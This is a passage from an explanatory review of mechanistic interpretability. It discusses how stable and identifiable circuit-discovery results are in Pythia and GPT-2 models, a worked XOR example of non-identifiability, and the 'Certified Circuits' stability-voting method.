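| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap index is 0.366 between a circuit for rare words and a circuit for common words, and 0.385 between two circuits for equally common words. Nearly all of the difference between the rare-word and common-word circuits therefore comes from rerunning the search, so their low overlap is weak evidence of specialisation. Only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three runs on the same frequency band, yet circuits worked about as well on the prompts from another run as on their own.

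The supposedly specialised edges also helped with every band. In Pythia-1.4B, edges found for only one band raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five sets were enough to achieve nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The researchers call this "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised but behave alike.

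One likely reason is that the band-specific edges are borderline. When the researchers ranked all edges with EAP-IG, these edges typically fell at or beyond the cut-off for a circuit of the same size, while core edges ranked well inside it. When several edges can do the same job, small differences between prompts can determine which of them ACDC keeps.

The same pattern appeared in a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, with another 75 circuits. Edges found in at least three of the five circuits recovered nearly all of the accuracy, and band-specific edges transferred almost fully. Only Pythia-410M showed a reliable advantage, of 1.9 percentage points, for a circuit's own band.

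However, the copying circuits are not completely interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. The edges missing from the common-word circuits don't imply that the model copies rare words by a different mechanism, but an analyst who relied on those circuits would miss part of how it copies them.

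Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on a given prompt 78–93% of the time, but this doesn't show that they fail on the same prompts. With average accuracies of 88–96%, two circuits with completely independent errors would agree about 79–92% of the time. In another test, the researchers swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands, and the same four models gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the stream may already contain little more than the answer.

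The own-band advantage is small, at 0.016–0.029 in accuracy, but statistically significant in every model. The researchers suspect that resample ablation causes it, because it vanished under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. However, zero ablation reduced the three larger models to near chance, so there was little accuracy left to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those three models was two to four times as large as under resampling, so a small amount of real specialisation remains possible.

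### A task with two known mechanisms

To check that the test could find a difference when one existed, the researchers built a task with two known mechanisms. The first token of the prompt tells the model which rule to follow. Under one rule, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the last token and copies what came after it. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and gives the fixed partner it memorised for the last token during training.

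Seven of ten small transformers learned both rules in training. In six of those seven, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not memory, while ablating MLPs damaged memory but not copying. This check came before any circuit search, so it is independent evidence that the two rules rely on different components.

In all six models, the search result was very different from the one for word frequency. Circuits from repeated runs on the same rule had a mean index of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on one another's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. When tested on the other rule, they chose the right answer over the rival rule's answer only 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

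The method can therefore detect two mechanisms that are almost completely separate, but the control doesn't show that the method would detect partial specialisation, or rival mechanisms that arise naturally in a large pretrained model. The main experiment could reliably detect only own-band advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also treats an edge as the same edge at every token position, so two bands' circuits would transfer perfectly even if the bands used one edge at different positions. The evidence covers one family of models, two tasks and one way of varying the input, so it doesn't settle whether the template groups that Wu and colleagues found involve different mechanisms.

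### When no amount of data picks out one circuit

More prompts reduce sampling noise, but they can't help if several circuits fit the model's behaviour equally well. Researchers call this non-identifiability. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six components:

| Component | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
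|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six outputs with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the result is always x₂.

Component v₁ alone also gives x₂. Components v₂ and v₄ together do too, because x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂. These two circuits share no component, but both match the full network on every input. They suggest different algorithms, since one copies x₂ and the other recovers it from two signals that involve x₁.

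The example also shows that a stable result need not be unique. Suppose a greedy search starts with all six components and removes any component it can without making the output wrong. It can remove v₆, but removing any one of the other five changes the output on some inputs. The search therefore returns the same five components for any removal order or sample, as long as it tests all four inputs. The Jaccard index is 1, but the search misses two much smaller circuits that are just as faithful.

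Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied this systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they trained small networks on Boolean functions and enumerated every valid explanation, both by finding a circuit and then interpreting it and by proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. They found networks with several zero-error circuits, single circuits with several valid interpretations, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of explanations grew sharply with network size.

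In their later study, Méloux and colleagues distinguish this problem of non-identifiability from the instability they measure. An unstable search doesn't prove non-identifiability, because noise and approximation error can also cause instability. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between bootstrap circuits sometimes clustered around more than one value. This could happen because the search switched between a few distinct solutions or because a handful of edges were near the cut-off. Adding prompts could help distinguish these explanations, since borderline edges should settle as the sample grows, unless they are exactly tied. If the circuits still differ, the analyst can test whether each is faithful on the same held-out prompts.

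### Circuits with a stability guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a way to keep only the components that survive changes to the dataset. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with a fixed probability p.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain, and repeat both steps, usually 1,000 times.
3. Keep a component if the share of runs that include it is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 95%. Reject it if the share that exclude it is above τ.
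4. Abstain on all other components, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

The kept and rejected components come with a guarantee that covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

In the main image experiments, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, which gives 1.17, so r = 1. If one example is replaced, the procedure deletes it anyway in 60% of runs, and the edit makes no difference in those runs. The vote can change by at most 40 percentage points, so a component with 95% of the vote keeps at least 55%. A guarantee against five edits at the same threshold requires a deletion rate of about 0.89, which leaves each run with about 11% of the data.

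This reasoning shows that a component keeps its majority, but not that it keeps the 95% of the vote it needs to stay in the circuit. Suppose a search always includes an edge unless one unusual prompt is present. Adding that prompt lowers the edge's vote from 100% to 60%, because only the runs that happen to delete the prompt still include the edge. A second analysis would then abstain and leave the edge out. The claim in *Certified Circuits* that the circuit "provably remains unchanged" is therefore too strong.

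Anani and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers, but they also tested it on GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG to search for circuits. On IOI and greater-than, both the certified and the ordinary circuits reached 100% accuracy on the kind of prompts used to find them, but the certified circuits had 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on greater-than. Anani and colleagues chose the deletion rate and threshold separately for each task and reported the best combination, which gives the certified circuits some advantage.

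On ImageNet, a standard image collection, the certified circuits scored 95%, the ordinary circuits 83% and the full model 78%. Because the certified circuits scored 17 points above the model, they weren't reproducing its behaviour. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that called everything a crocodile would score 100%. Their rediscovery test is more relevant to stability. They searched for circuits again on collections of unusual or corrupted images and compared the new circuits with the originals. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, although the overlap varied widely for both on one collection.

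Like any strict consensus, the vote leaves out interchangeable edges, because different runs select different ones. Its guarantee covers only a limited number of edits, so it doesn't extend to a dataset written in a new template. Hadad and colleagues instead guarantee that a fixed circuit matches the model on every input within a continuous region around given images. According to Anani and colleagues, this requires exact verification, which has restricted it to small models.

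### When different circuits mean different mechanisms

To interpret a difference between two circuits, the analyst needs to know how much circuits differ when only the sample changes, and how well each circuit works on the prompts used to find the other. In the table, a condition is a kind of prompt, such as prompts from one template or one frequency band.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
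| Circuits overlap as much between conditions as between repeated runs on one condition | The condition has no visible effect on the circuit |
| Circuits overlap less between conditions, but each works on the other's prompts | The condition affects which edges the search selects; there is no evidence of different mechanisms |
| One circuit works on both conditions and the other only on its own | The second circuit may be incomplete; compare the two at equal size |
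| Each circuit works on new prompts from its own condition and fails on the other's | The mechanisms probably differ, if both circuits are faithful on their own prompts |
| Circuits contain the same edges | The mechanism may still differ, because the edges can carry different signals |

Word frequency in the Pythia models mostly fits the second row, though Pythia-1.4B is closer to the third. The two-rule control fits the fourth. The two template groups in GPT-2 small could fit any of the middle three rows. Measuring the accuracy of each group's circuit on the other group's templates would show which one fits.

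But successful transfer doesn't prove that two circuits use the same mechanism. In the six-component network, v₁ alone and the pair v₂ and v₄ both work on every input, but they compute x₂ in different ways. Distinguishing them requires intervening inside the circuits. Flipping v₂ changes the output of the pair but not of the circuit that contains only v₁. In the full network, flipping either v₁ or v₂ changes the output, so neither small circuit fully accounts for what the network does.
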